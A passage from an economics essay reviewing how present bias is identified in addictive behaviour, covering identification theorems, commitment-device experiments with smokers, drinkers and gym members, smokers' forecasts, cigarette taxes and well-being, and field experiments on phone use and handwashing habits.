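K is the ratio of 0.60 that identified A in the test with prices two months ahead. Next period's smoking depends on the price in the period after it, so its coefficient contains information about how fast the effect of distant prices fades. The Russian test is, in effect, another way to measure what Gruber and Köszegi couldn't, and it has the same weakness. If a period is a year instead of a month, and the standard error is 0.7, a result of 0.84 is less than a quarter of a standard error from 1. Distinguishing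 0.84 from 1 would take about 75 times as many observations.

The Russian studies show that the general equation can be estimated, but they provide no evidence of present bias and very little against it.

### What timing alone can't show

Both tests assume that utility is quadratic, which fixes how responses to different prices must be related. Other economists have asked what behaviour reveals if the shape of utility is unknown. Some prove that β can't be identified and others prove that it can, but they consider different kinds of data.

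Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, consider someone who has to complete a task before a deadline, such as filing a tax return. A person who waits until the last minute may be present-biased, but a time-consistent person may also wait in the hope of an easier day, because the task is harder on some days than others.

They make the problem as easy as they can for the observer, who knows the exact probability that the person finishes on each day and knows that costs and benefits come from the same distribution every day. They prove that the chance of finishing, for someone who hasn't yet finished, never falls as the deadline approaches. But any pattern that meets this condition fits every combination of β and δ under some distribution of costs and benefits, whether the person is sophisticated or fully naive, so the observer can't infer β even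 if δ is known.

In practice, researchers usually assume a particular distribution for payoffs. Heidhues and Strack give an example in which the person is time-consistent (β = 1) and her payoffs are uniformly distributed. The observer knows δ and the mean and variance of the payoffs, but wrongly assumes that they follow a normal, log-normal, logistic or extreme value distribution. His estimate of β ranges from 0.561 to 0.819, depending on which distribution he assumes and whether he takes her to be sophisticated or naive. Some of these models fit so well that he would be unlikely to notice the mistake with limited data.

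The same difficulty would affect a study of when smokers quit before a tax starts. A smoker who quits in the last week might have procrastinated, or she might have been waiting for a less stressful week. The theorem doesn't apply exactly, because her habit stock changes while she waits, but a changing stock gives the observer more unknowns.

### News that changes only the future

Unlike a deadline, a cigarette tax announced in advance changes the future price while today's price stays the same. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) show why this matters. They study people who repeatedly choose from a short list of options, such as smoking or not smoking, in circumstances the researcher can observe.

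Their first theorem is as discouraging as Heidhues and Strack's. Once the researcher sets the utility of one option to zero as a reference point, any pair of β and δ can fit the choices perfectly, with exactly one set of utilities for the other options. People who smoke more than their future health seems to justify may give the future little weight, or they may enjoy smoking a great deal.

To make progress, the researcher needs an exclusion restriction, which here means an assumption that an option gives the same immediate utility in two situations with different futures. For example, a cigarette may be just as pleasant and cost just as much the week after a tax announcement as the week before. Any change in smoking between those weeks must then come from the expected tax. Abbring and colleagues prove that two such restrictions usually narrow β and δ down to a finite number of pairs. With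 ten periods and both restrictions in the first, there can be as many as 81 pairs, although many of them may be impossible values.

Their three-period example shows why one announcement isn't enough. In the second period, the person has only one later period to consider, and she gives it a weight of βδ. Her choices can reveal this product, but additional restrictions in the same period only reveal it again. To separate β from δ, the researcher must also observe a choice in the first period, when the person has two later periods to consider. Gruber and Köszegi's test requires a price two months away for much the same reason.

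The restriction may be false. For example, anti-smoking publicity during a tax debate may make cigarettes less enjoyable as soon as the state announces the tax. The theorem also assumes that people are sophisticated and correctly predict how their circumstances will change, so it doesn't cover a naive smoker who is sure she will quit next month.

Even when the assumptions hold, Abbring and colleagues find that β and δ are hard to estimate separately. The two are nearly interchangeable in the equations, so a researcher can estimate their product quite precisely and still know little about either one. Gruber and Köszegi's estimates were therefore imprecise partly because of this problem, and not only because of the American tax laws they had to work with.

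Identification also fails if news about the future doesn't change what people do. Consider someone who lives off her savings and whose utility is the logarithm of her spending. With a yearly δ of 0.95 and a β of 0.7, she spends 7 percent of her wealth each year, whatever the interest rate and whether she is naive or sophisticated. An exponential discounter with a δ of 0.93 does the same. The present-biased saver's spending always matches some consistent person's plan, even though she would like to save more in future than she will, so more data on interest rates and spending could never separate the two. This example doesn't conflict with Abbring and colleagues' theorem, which excludes cases where the equations have infinitely many solutions.

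### Using the end of the horizon, or a longer memory

Stronger assumptions can determine both β and δ uniquely. Tsubota (2022), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, also studies sophisticated people but assumes that their decisions end at a known date, that the utility of each option stays the same from period to period, and that certain options give equal utility. If tastes don't change, then changes in behaviour over time must reflect the fact that fewer periods remain.

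Such a model might suit workers approaching retirement. It suits smokers less well, because they have no obvious last period and their tastes change as their habit grows. A researcher could include the habit stock among the observed circumstances, but would then have to measure it.

Schiraldi and Levy (2020), in *Identification of Intertemporal Preferences in History-Dependent Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use the fact that past choices can affect present ones, as they do with addictive goods. In standard models, the order of a person's choices reveals nothing more about her tastes once the researcher knows the circumstances in which she made each one. The order becomes informative only if her utility or available options depend on at least the last two periods. For exponential discounters, they show that it can then identify the discount factor δ without any assumption about the utility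 of a reference option.

The usual equation for rational addiction has that short memory, while a stock that fades gradually has a longer one. But Schiraldi and Levy also need some options whose utilities differ across histories in a known way, and a craving of unknown strength doesn't provide this. To separate β from δ, they need still more, such as a choice that commits the person only after a delay, and buying an ordinary pack of cigarettes involves no commitment.

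In these theorems, identifying present bias from choices alone depends on observing situations with the same present but different futures. Heidhues and Strack's observer has no such situations. Abbring and colleagues assume at least two, Tsubota gets them from the approaching end date, and Schiraldi and Levy get them from the way past choices restrict or alter later ones. Announced taxes provide some of this variation for smokers, but the smokers' responses combine the effects of long-run harm, craving and discounting.

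Abbring and colleagues conclude that researchers should look more directly for the preference reversals that define present bias. They suggest studying people who are willing to restrict their own future choices for no immediate benefit.

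## What commitment, forecasts and well-being reveal

The smoker with β = 0.7 in the earlier example resolves in March not to smoke in April and then smokes, for a pleasure worth 8 that month and a harm worth 10 in May. A fine of 2 for smoking in April, agreed in March, would stop her, because smoking would then be worth 8 − 2 − 0.7 × 10 = −1 to her in April. In March she values smoking in April at 0.7 × (8 − 10) = −1.4, so if she foresees that she would otherwise smoke, she will agree to the fine and even pay up to 1.4 to have it in place.

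A smoker who discounts exponentially with δ = 0.7 also smokes in April, and the same fine would stop her. But in March she values that month of smoking at 0.7, so she doesn't want the fine. A naive smoker with β = 0.7 doesn't want it either, because she is sure she won't smoke.

| Smoker | Value she puts on the fine in March | What she expects to do without it | What she does without it | What the fine does for her, by her March preferences |
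|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | −0.7 | Smoke | Smokes | −0.7 |
| Naive | 0 | Abstain | Smokes | +1.4 |
| Sophisticated | +1.4 | Smoke | Smokes | +1.4 |

An observer who sees only that all three smoke in April can't tell them apart. He could offer them the fine, compare their forecasts with what they do, or find out whether they are better off when a government imposes something like the fine on everyone.

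### Paying to make smoking worse

Gruber and Köszegi distinguish quitting aids, which make it less unpleasant not to smoke, from self-control devices, which make it less pleasant to smoke. Many smokers buy quitting aids such as nicotine patches, but this is not evidence against rational addiction, because a rational addict who wants to stop might buy them too. She has no use for a self-control device, which would do nothing if she was going to abstain anyway and would only make smoking less pleasant if she chose to smoke. Yet people do use such devices. They bet with friends that they will quit, or tell everyone they are quitting so that smoking becomes embarrassing. In one study that Gruber and Köszegi cite, smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above a daily limit.

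In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Giné, Karlan and Zinman tested a more formal commitment device in the Philippines. A bank offered 781 randomly chosen smokers an account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. Smokers who then passed a urine test for nicotine got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity. Eighty-three smokers (11 percent) signed up. By the end they had deposited an average of about 550 pesos ($11) each, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time.

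A year after the offer, the bank gave everyone it could find a surprise test. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, in which roughly 9 to 15 percent passed, depending on how one counts the people who weren't tested. The threat of losing $11 could make a rational addict quit too, so this result doesn't itself show present bias, but a rational addict wouldn't volunteer for the threat.

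The threat may not have been what people wanted, though. The bank also sent someone every week to collect deposits from most account holders. In the first town, where this service was assigned at random, the trial's counts imply that about 22 percent of smokers signed up when it was included and 4 percent when it wasn't. Giné and colleagues suggest that the visits could be part of the commitment, since smokers wouldn't want to smell of smoke when the collector came. But some people may just have liked having their savings picked up. One man told interviewers that he joined to save for medicine for his wife, who had cancer. A rational addict who was about to quit anyway could also have used the account just to save.

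The demand was much stronger among the 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, whom Schilbach (2019) studied in *Alcohol and Self-Control*. The men reported having between 3 and 9 drinks a day. For three weeks they came to an office each evening and took a breathalyser test. Some could choose how Schilbach would pay them for the following week. One scheme paid a man 60 rupees for a visit if he had been drinking and 120 if he was sober. The other paid a fixed amount either way, and each man offered the choice made it three times, with the fixed amount set at 90, 120 and 150 rupees.

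A man who expects to be sober most evenings earns more under the sobriety scheme than from a fixed 90 rupees, so choosing the scheme over that payment does not show that he wants commitment. But the scheme never paid more than 120 rupees a visit, and about half the men still preferred it to a fixed 120. About a third preferred it to a fixed 150, giving up at least 30 rupees a visit, a tenth of a typical day's earnings, so that they would be paid less when they drank.

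Random assignment to the sobriety scheme raised the share of men who turned up sober by about 13 percentage points. Their total drinking hardly changed, because they mostly waited to drink until after the visit. So they seem to have wanted help staying sober during the day, but they may not have wanted to drink less overall.

The men may have chosen sobriety to please the people running the study. Schilbach answers that a lot of money was at stake, that the men chose three times and could learn that nothing bad happened to those who came drunk, and that participants in other studies had the same reason to please but rarely paid for commitment. The argument from learning is weaker than it looks, because few men experienced the consequences of turning down 150 rupees. To keep average payments similar across groups, Schilbach put the choice involving 90 rupees into effect nine times out of ten.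 I still find it hard to believe that a third of these men gave up that much money just to please the researchers.

Even people who sincerely want commitment need not have a β below 1. In some economic models, people make consistent plans but find it unpleasant to resist temptation, so they might pay to have it removed. Both explanations count against Becker and Murphy's theory, in which resisting temptation is not unpleasant.

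### Why so few people commit

If 11 percent of smokers accept a commitment device, the other 89 percent may still include people with self-control problems. The naive smoker in the table would gain as much from the device as the sophisticated one, but she sees no need for it. She may also be the smoker who most needs help, because she can go on for years planning to quit next month. O'Donoghue and Rabin find that in realistic settings, self-control problems are a plausible cause of severely harmful addiction only when people are at least partly unaware of them.

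Sophisticated people can have good reasons to refuse commitment too. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, considers someone who loses money every day she puts off a task. The effort it takes varies from day to day, so she wants to be able to wait for an easy day. A binding deadline would stop her from procrastinating, but it might force her to do the task on a day when it is very hard.

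The gain from the deadline is small. Suppose the effort costs her between $0 and $40, with all amounts equally likely, and her β is 0.7. Laibson's equations then imply that she wants a deadline only if each day of delay costs her between about $11 and $37. If delay is cheaper, she prefers to be free to wait, and if it is more expensive, she will do the task immediately anyway. Even inside this range, the deadline is never worth more than about $2 to her, so she won't pay $5 to set one up. If she is partly naive and expects her future β to be 0.85, she thinks the deadline is worth at most 46 cents.

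Smoking is a different problem, but a smoker has similar reasons to hesitate. She may want to quit and still worry that she will lose her job next month, start smoking again and lose her deposit as well. Price matters a great deal in practice. Schilbach cites an experiment on work tasks in which 59 percent of students were willing to restrict their future choices for free, and 9 percent when it cost 25 cents. Laibson adds that hardly any commitment products have appeared on the market without the involvement of behavioral economists or their students. (Karlan was president of one such company, stickK, and Zinman advised it.)

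### Why some people commit by mistake

Two-thirds of the Filipino smokers who opened an account failed the test at six months and lost their money. Some may have thought the gamble worth taking. But many were probably partly naive, knowing that they needed a penalty but misjudging how large it had to be. In a savings experiment described in *When Commitment Fails*, 55 percent of people defaulted even though they had chosen their own savings plans and penalties for missing payments. Signing up for a commitment can therefore reveal a self-control problem even when the commitment leaves the person worse off.

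Others may sign up without having the problem. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went often enough over the next four weeks. The conditional payment can be better only as a way to make oneself go. Even so, 64 percent chose it when the target was 8 visits, 49 percent when it was 12 and 32 percent when it was 16.

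These figures are weaker evidence of self-control problems than they look. Carrera and colleagues also offered the members $80 on condition that they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27 and 34 percent accepted. It's hard to see why so many gym members would pay for help staying away from the gym. In a later version of the paper, Carrera and colleagues report that about half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. They think some people misjudged what the contracts were worth, or felt they ought to accept whatever the researchers offered.

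With a yes-or-no choice, such mistakes don't cancel out. If 5 percent of people really want a contract and everyone chooses wrongly 10 percent of the time, 14 percent will sign. Mistakes could therefore explain much of the 11 percent take-up in the Philippines. However, about 80 percent of the smokers who opened an account made further deposits, which would be unlikely if they had opened it by mistake. The rickshaw drivers are harder to judge, because Schilbach never offered to pay them more for arriving drunk. If a quarter of them had accepted that offer, his result would be much weaker evidence that drivers wanted commitment.

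Carrera and colleagues also told some members, truthfully, that people at this gym tend to overestimate how often they will go. This made the contracts less popular, when it should have made them more popular if commitment were simply a remedy for known weakness. The drop makes sense when visits are uncertain, because a woman who realizes that she will probably skip the gym also realizes that she will probably lose the $80. Demand for commitment can therefore fall as self-knowledge improves. In the same study, demand for commitment was also unrelated to a separate measure of how much people wanted to change their own behaviour.

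So the rickshaw drivers are good evidence that some people aren't rational addicts, and the Filipino smokers are somewhat weaker evidence. But neither take-up rate is a usable estimate of how many people are present-biased.

### Smokers who expect to quit

Naive people are easier to detect by asking what they think they will do. A naive smoker predicts that she will behave like an exponential discounter, so she always underestimates how much she will smoke. Gruber and Köszegi cite a survey of American high school seniors who smoked, in which 56 percent said they wouldn't be smoking in five years. Five years later, 31 percent had quit.

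This gap is weaker evidence of misjudgment than it seems. A student who says she won't be smoking may mean only that she is more likely to quit than not. If each of the 56 percent had a chance of quitting just above one half and knew it, quitters from this group would make up about 28 percent of all the smokers. A few quitters among the rest could bring the total to 31 percent, even if every student had judged her own chances correctly.

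This can't explain the figures for heavy smokers. Among students who smoked more than a pack a day, 74 percent of those who had said they would stop were still smoking five years later, about the same as the 72 percent among those who had said they would carry on. If the first group had been right to think they would probably quit, at least half of them should have done so.

Such a survey would not detect a sophisticated smoker, because she correctly expects to smoke, just as an exponential smoker does. To detect her, a researcher also has to know what she would like to do, and asking whether she wants to quit isn't enough. Gruber and Köszegi report that eight in ten American smokers say they want to quit. But a rational addict might say the same, meaning that she would love to be a nonsmoker but can't face withdrawal.

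The students may also have been wrong because, at 18, they did not know how addictive cigarettes are, rather than because they were naive about present bias. In that case their forecasts should improve with experience, so it matters whether older smokers make the same mistake. Gruber and Köszegi know of no evidence on adults' specific predictions, so they point to attempts to quit. American smokers tried to quit about once every eight and a half months on average, and 54 percent of serious attempts failed within a week. Gruber and Köszegi admit that a time-consistent smoker might try repeatedly, either to learn how hard quitting is or in the hope of finding an easy time to do it, but they doubt that people learn so slowly or that circumstances vary so much.

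I'm less sure that repeated failure to quit shows naivety. An attempt that fails within a week means only a few bad days, so a smoker who gives herself a 5 percent chance may reasonably think it worth trying every year. Her failures are evidence of naivety only if she expected to succeed, and counts of failed attempts don't measure what she expected.

Circumstances can also change for everyone at once. Students who leave school in the same year face the same cigarette prices and the same job market. If the next few years are more stressful than anyone expected, most of their forecasts will be wrong in the same direction, and surveying more students from that year won't average out the errors. A researcher would need forecasts from many different years.

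Smokers may also misjudge their future cravings, even if they have no present bias. Someone who has just put out a cigarette can easily underestimate how much she will want one tomorrow, because she projects her present state of mind onto the future. Economists call this projection bias. Chaloupka, Levy and White (2019), in *Estimating Biases in Smoking Cessation*, ran a randomised experiment to separate projection bias from present bias and from naivety about present bias. They estimate that smokers are present-biased on average and only partly aware of it. They also found that smokers expected a period of abstinence to have no effect on whether they would abstain later, when in fact it helped, and that smokers didn't notice this even afterwards. Because smokers were too pessimistic about the effect of abstaining, a survey that combines all their errors could understate their naivety as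 easily as overstate it.

### Taxes and smokers' happiness

A rational addict could have cut down before a tax increase but chose not to. The tax takes money from her and gives her no new option, so it makes her worse off unless she benefits from the revenue. For a present-biased smoker, the tax can work like the fine in the table, and it can help her even if she is naive and would never have asked for it. Evidence that taxes make smokers happier could therefore reveal present bias in smokers whether or not they are aware of it, while demand for commitment reveals it only in those who are.

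Gruber and Mullainathan (2002), in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, looked for this in surveys from the United States and Canada. The Canadian surveys covered 100,663 people between 1985 and 1998, according to the World Database of Happiness entry *Gruber & Mullainathan (2006)*, and asked them to rate their happiness on a four-point scale. Gruber and Mullainathan predicted who was likely to smoke and tested whether these people became happier relative to everyone else when taxes rose. They used predicted smokers because a tax increase makes some smokers quit, so the people who still smoke afterwards are a different group. In both countries, likely smokers became relatively happier after tax increases. They concluded that the time-inconsistent model fits smokers better and that higher taxes improve welfare.

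The comparison with unlikely smokers controls for anything that makes the whole population happier when taxes rise, but not for changes that particularly affect the kind of people who smoke. For example, if a state spends its tobacco revenue on health care for poor people, and poor people smoke more than others, likely smokers could become happier without smoking any less.

A deeper problem is that a rational addict maximizes her discounted lifetime utility, while a survey measures how she feels now. Suppose a smoker's utility is 3 a month while she smokes. If she quits, it will be −20 for one month and then 5 a month forever. She discounts exponentially, with δ = 0.9 a month. Carrying on is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 to her and quitting is worth −20 + 0.9 × 5/(1 − 0.9) = 25, so she carries on. Now a tax reduces her utility while smoking from 3 to 2 a month. Carrying on is then worth only 20,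 so she quits. The tax has lowered her discounted lifetime utility by 5, but from the second month onwards she will report in any survey that she is happier than before the tax.

A δ of 0.9 a month implies great impatience, and a more patient smoker would have to dread withdrawal much more for the example to work. But the example shows that a happier smoker isn't necessarily present-biased. A researcher would have to follow the same people through withdrawal and decide how much the bad months should count.

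Leicester and Levell (2016), in *Anti-Smoking Policies and Smoker Well-Being*, used a British survey that followed the same people from 1991 to 2008, so they could identify likely smokers from each person's smoking history. The government raised tobacco taxes faster than inflation for much of this period, and the real tax on a pack rose from £2.32 in 1993 to £3.81 in 2000. They found that higher taxes modestly increased the psychological well-being of likely smokers relative to other people. They found no such effect from bans on smoking in public places.

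The difference between the two policies could mean that taxes help people smoke less while bans only change where they smoke. Leicester and Levell cite several studies in which bans had no significant effect on how many people smoked. But the evidence on bans also comes from a better comparison. Scotland introduced its ban in March 2006 and England in July 2007, so for over a year researchers could compare smokers under a ban with smokers without one. Tobacco taxes rose everywhere in Britain at the same time, so if likely smokers were becoming happier relative to other people during the 1990s for some unrelated reason, this would be hard to distinguish from an effect of the tax.

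A survey showing that a tax made smokers less happy wouldn't establish rational addiction either. A present-biased smoker who keeps smoking pays the higher price for every pack, and unless the government returns the revenue to her, the extra expense can easily outweigh the benefit of smoking a little less.

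## Experiments that measure anticipation and self-control together

Smoker A, who is present-biased, and smoker B, the rational addict, cut down almost identically before an announced price rise. But only A would use a free cigarette case that locked itself after the fifth cigarette of the day, because today she wants to smoke less tomorrow than she knows she will. A researcher could therefore announce a price rise to one random group and offer the cases to another. Cuts made before the rise would show how much people take the future into account, and demand for the cases would show whether they want protection from their own later choices.

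It is hard to restrict a smoker's access to cigarettes, because the smoker can always buy another pack, but a phone can block its own apps and record exactly how long someone uses them. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ran an experiment measuring anticipation and self-control together among American phone users between March and July 2020.

The study recruited people through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't mention phone use. About 26,000 people clicked, 2,053 reached the treatments, and the results cover 1,933 of them. All had Android phones and were aged 18 to 64. They were younger, more educated and more often female than American adults overall. Before the treatments began, they used their phones for an average of 333 minutes a day, including 153 minutes on six apps: Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the study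 counts as one app.

### A bonus that started three weeks later

A random quarter of the participants learned that they would be paid for using the six apps less, but only during a three-week period starting three weeks later. They would get $50 for every hour they cut from their average daily use, up to $150, or $2.50 for each hour given up. Allcott and colleagues measured the reduction against each person's use before the announcement, so nobody could earn more by using the phone heavily while waiting.

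While the bonus was in force, people with it used the apps 56 minutes a day (39 percent) less than people without it. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after it ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. They could no longer earn anything by cutting back, so the remaining difference looks like the result of a weaker habit.

These three numbers are enough to measure the habit. Let ρ be the share of the habit stock that survives a three-week period (1 − d in the earlier notation), and let λ again be the response to the stock. A cut of 56 minutes leaves the next period's stock lower by 56ρ, so the next cut is 56λρ, which has to equal 19. The cut after that is λ(19ρ + 56ρ²), which has to equal 12. Dividing the second equation by the first gives

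ρ = 12/19 − 19/56 = 0.29

or 0.299 with unrounded figures, and λ is then about 1.15. An extra minute a day on the apps for three weeks therefore leads to another 0.34 minutes a day in the next three weeks and 0.10 in the three after that.

With a habit this strong, someone who looks ahead should start cutting down as soon as she hears about the bonus, because that will make the paid cuts easier. Allcott and colleagues calculate that a fully forward-looking person would cut 16.1 minutes a day in advance. Their participants cut 5.1 minutes, a marginally significant estimate. The most useful cuts come just before the bonus starts, because half of the stock disappears in about 12 days if 30 percent survives three weeks. But most of the 5.1 minutes came from the first half of the wait. The bonus group had also used the apps slightly less than the others in the last 11 days before the announcement,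 so part of the difference may be chance. In the second half of the wait, people cut 1.96 minutes a day, which is 12 percent of the prediction and not clearly different from zero.

### Limits that people set for tomorrow

A separate random draw gave 60 percent of the participants a phone feature that let them set a daily time limit for each app. Any change to a limit took effect the next day, so people had to choose their limits in advance. When an app's time ran out, they could get more after a delay of 0, 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all, depending on the version they were randomly assigned.

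At some point, 89 percent of the group set limits that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78 percent still had such limits in the final three weeks. Nobody paid them to set limits, and a rational addict would gain nothing by doing so. Over 12 weeks, having the feature reduced use of the six apps by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. About 12 of those minutes moved to other apps on the same phone.

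Mistaken acceptance, which sometimes occurs with commitment contracts, is unlikely to explain demand here because participants had their limits for weeks and could relax them at any time. The surveys probably did inflate demand, though, by walking people through choosing limits that matched their own ideal use. Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the feature alone would have had a smaller effect. Only about 5 percent of people who took the first survey said they already used an app to limit their phone use.

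The researchers also asked people to forecast their own use and paid them for accuracy. People with neither the bonus nor the limits underestimated their use over the next three weeks by 6.1 minutes a day, about 4 percent, even though they had just seen in the survey how much they had used the apps in the previous three weeks. The error was small, but they repeated it in every survey.

| Observation | Result | What it measures |
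|---|---|---|
| Use in the three weeks before the bonus | 5.1 minutes a day lower | Whether people act on the habit in advance |
| Use during the bonus | 56 minutes lower | How strongly use responds to price |
| Use in the two periods after the bonus | 19, then 12 minutes lower | How strong the habit is and how fast it fades |
| Use with limits available | 22 minutes lower | Self-control problems |
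| Use compared with people's own forecasts | 6.1 minutes higher | Naivety |
| Payment people would give up to keep the limits | $4.20 for three weeks | Awareness of self-control problems |

The results in the table are averages over different random groups. On average, phone users barely cut down in advance and have some trouble with self-control, but these results don't show whether both are true of the same people. At the start, 42 percent of participants said they used their phones the right amount. Some of them could be rational addicts, which an average would not reveal.

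### Why people barely cut down early

The participants must have known that using the apps less now would make it easier to use them less later, although they mostly didn't act on it. Before the bonus began, they predicted that it would reduce their use by 52 minutes a day, close to the actual reduction of 56, and that part of the reduction would last after the payments stopped. If anything, they overestimated how much would last.

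Allcott and colleagues explain this by projection bias, in which people act as if their cravings will stay as they are today. They estimate that people paid attention to only about 10 percent of the habit when deciding how much to use the apps. But this estimate depends on how their model represents self-control problems. People in the model act in the moment as if an hour on the apps were worth γ dollars more than they would have said in advance, and they do not discount the future by β. A higher γ makes the present more tempting but does not change the weight on the future, which the researchers assume is 0.997 per three weeks. Within the model, then, only inattention can explain why people responded so little in advance.

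Present bias could also explain some of the shortfall. A naive person with β = 0.7 counts only 70 percent of the benefit of easier cuts later, so she would cut about 11 minutes in advance instead of 16. Present bias alone would reduce the cut to 1.96 minutes only if β were about 0.12, and even the full 5.1 minutes would require a β of about 0.3. Both values are far below the usual estimates, so inattention, or something like it, probably accounts for most of the shortfall. The exact split is unknown, because someone with β = 0.7 who attends to 17 percent of the habit makes roughly the same early cut as someone with β = 1 who attends to 12 percent.

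The instructions may also have discouraged early cuts in screen time. To prevent confusion, the researchers sent the bonus group three text messages that gave the dates and included the sentence "There is no bonus for changing your screen time before then." This was true, but a participant could easily take it as advice not to cut back yet.

Another possible reason is the kind of reward. The bonus was proportional to the reduction, up to its cap, and in Somasundaram, Zimmermann and Pham's phone trials only fixed daily targets led people to cut down early. People who get nothing if they miss a target have a good reason to practise, because they lose more by starting unprepared than they would under a bonus that pays a little for every minute cut.

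Whatever the reason, a small early response is grounds for interpreting older tests cautiously. Allcott and colleagues point out that a study can reject pure myopia even if people ignore most of the habit they are forming. The new mothers who smoked less before a tax increase gave some weight to the future, but nobody knows how much they would have cut down if they had given it full weight.

### From 22 minutes to a third of social media use

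The researchers estimated temptation in dollars by comparing the effects of the limits and the bonus. A payment of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day, so reducing it by 60 minutes would take about $2.68 an hour. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks. A payment of 24.3/60 × $2.68 = $1.09 an hour would have had the same effect, so this is their estimate of γ. A tax of that size would bring use down to what people would choose in advance. By the same conversion, the 6.1-minute forecasting error is equivalent to 27 cents an hour, so people seem to underestimate their temptation by about a quarter.

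This is an internality measured in dollars, as in Gruber and Köszegi's tax calculations, but it doesn't determine β. A present-biased person ignores a share 1 − β of the future harm from each hour, so the tax needed to correct this is roughly (1 − β) times that harm. A tax of $1.09 is consistent with a β of 0.7 if an hour does $3.63 of later harm, or with a β of 0.9 if it does $10.90. Allcott and colleagues couldn't measure the habit's long-run effect on well-being, so they decline to make a full welfare calculation.

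The $1.09 figure is based on the assumption that the limits removed all temptation and nothing else. The true figure is higher if people snoozed the limits and gave in to some temptation, and lower if the limits sometimes blocked use that people would have approved of in advance, such as looking up directions late in the evening. Other methods in the study gave figures between about $1 and $3.

The headline estimate is that self-control problems cause 31 percent of use of the six apps. This is about twice the 16 percent that the limits achieved, because the model adds the effect of the habit. Without temptation, people use the apps less, their habit weakens, and they then want to use them less still. In the long run this multiplies the original effect by

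1 / [1 − λρ/(1 − ρ)] = 1.96

so a reduction of 24.3 minutes becomes about 48 minutes, or 31 percent of 153.

Participants should have achieved much of that reduction by the end of the experiment. With the estimated λ and ρ, the limits' effect should have grown from 24 minutes in the first three weeks to 33, 38 and 41 minutes in the following periods. Instead, it shrank to 19 minutes in the last week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that people lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. Either could be right. But a different habit response would undermine the multiplication, and if motivation faded, the long-run figure describes a world without temptation that no one has observed. The 16 percent figure is much more secure than the long-run one.

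The larger figure has nevertheless become the usual summary. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) presents the same experiment as evidence for policy, and The Hamilton Project (2026), which published the brief, attributes about a third of social media use to digital addiction. This is loose, because the researchers define addiction as habit and self-control problems together, and the one-third figure is only what self-control problems add when people also form habits. Removing both would reduce predicted use by about 99 minutes, or 65 percent. The researchers don't treat that reduction as a measure of harm, because a habit alone can be rational.

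### An announced incentive for a good habit

Washing your hands before dinner takes effort now and brings benefits later, the reverse of smoking, so present bias leads people to do too little of it. In one study in rural West Bengal, 57 percent of households said, unprompted, that they didn't wash with soap because they didn't have the habit.

*Habit Formation and Rational Addiction* (Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people build up such a habit in advance. The study included 2,943 households in 105 villages, according to the Global Handwashing Partnership's *Handwashing and Habit Formation*. A random subset received soap dispensers with hidden sensors that recorded the time of each use. Some of these households also got monitoring (reports on how often they washed), and some got monitoring plus tickets they could exchange for household goods.

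To test anticipation, the researchers told some households two months in advance that they would start receiving reports or that their daily tickets would triple. Every household already knew that a lottery would decide who got these extras, so hearing the result shouldn't have changed anyone's opinion of how useful handwashing was.

Households that expected monitoring washed 39 percent more than similar households that didn't, and the gap widened as the date approached. Forward-looking habit formation predicts this pattern, and the phone users didn't show it. Households that expected triple tickets didn't wash more in advance, but they had little to prepare for, because tripling the tickets raised washing by only 8 percent when it happened.

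Households apparently responded more to the prospect of monitoring than other households did to monitoring itself, which raised washing by 23 percent over having only a dispenser. This is strange, because a household preparing for monitoring would normally have less reason to wash than one already under it. The two comparisons cover different households and different months, and some of the gap may be noise. The news that someone would be checking may also have made some families feel watched straight away. Simpler explanations, such as pleasure at winning a lottery, are less likely because the households that expected triple tickets had won one too.

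Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2022) conclude in the published version of *Rational Habit Formation* that "people are rational about this habit formation", meaning that people recognize the habit and act on it. This doesn't imply that people are time-consistent.

Suppose washing tonight takes 5 units of effort and makes later washing easier, a benefit worth 6 units, or 8 once monitoring has been announced. A household with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 discounts the benefit to 4.2 before the announcement and doesn't wash. After the announcement, it discounts the benefit to 5.6 and washes. An exponential household with δ = 0.7 does the same. A household with β = 1 and δ = 1, the most patient of the three, washes in both cases, so the announcement has no effect on it.

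A commitment offer would separate the first two households, since only the present-biased one would commit a month ahead to washing on a later evening. Anticipation alone can show that households understand their habit, but not whether they wash as much as they would like to. If households do understand their habit, a health campaign can promise rewards early and get some of the benefit before paying for them.

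### Smokers who misjudge their cravings

Chaloupka, Levy and White's 2019 experiment applies these methods to quitting cigarettes. Allcott and colleagues count it among the few studies to estimate present bias and partial naivety from behavior outside the laboratory. Like other studies, it measures people's awareness of their self-control problems by how much they value an incentive, which avoids some of the problems with yes-or-no commitment offers.

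Suppose a programme will pay a smoker $40 if she stays off cigarettes for a week. She thinks she has a 30 percent chance of managing it without the money and a 50 percent chance with it. If she has no self-control problem, the offer is worth about $16 to her, which is $40 times the average of the two chances. That is less than the $20 she expects to collect, because part of the payment compensates her for abstaining when she would otherwise have smoked. Now suppose she knows that she gives in to cigarettes too easily, and that in advance she values a week of abstinence at $30 more than she will when the week comes. The offer raises her chance of abstaining by 20 points, so it is worth another $6 to her, or $22 in total. A value above $16 suggests that she wants the added incentive to abstain as well as the money.

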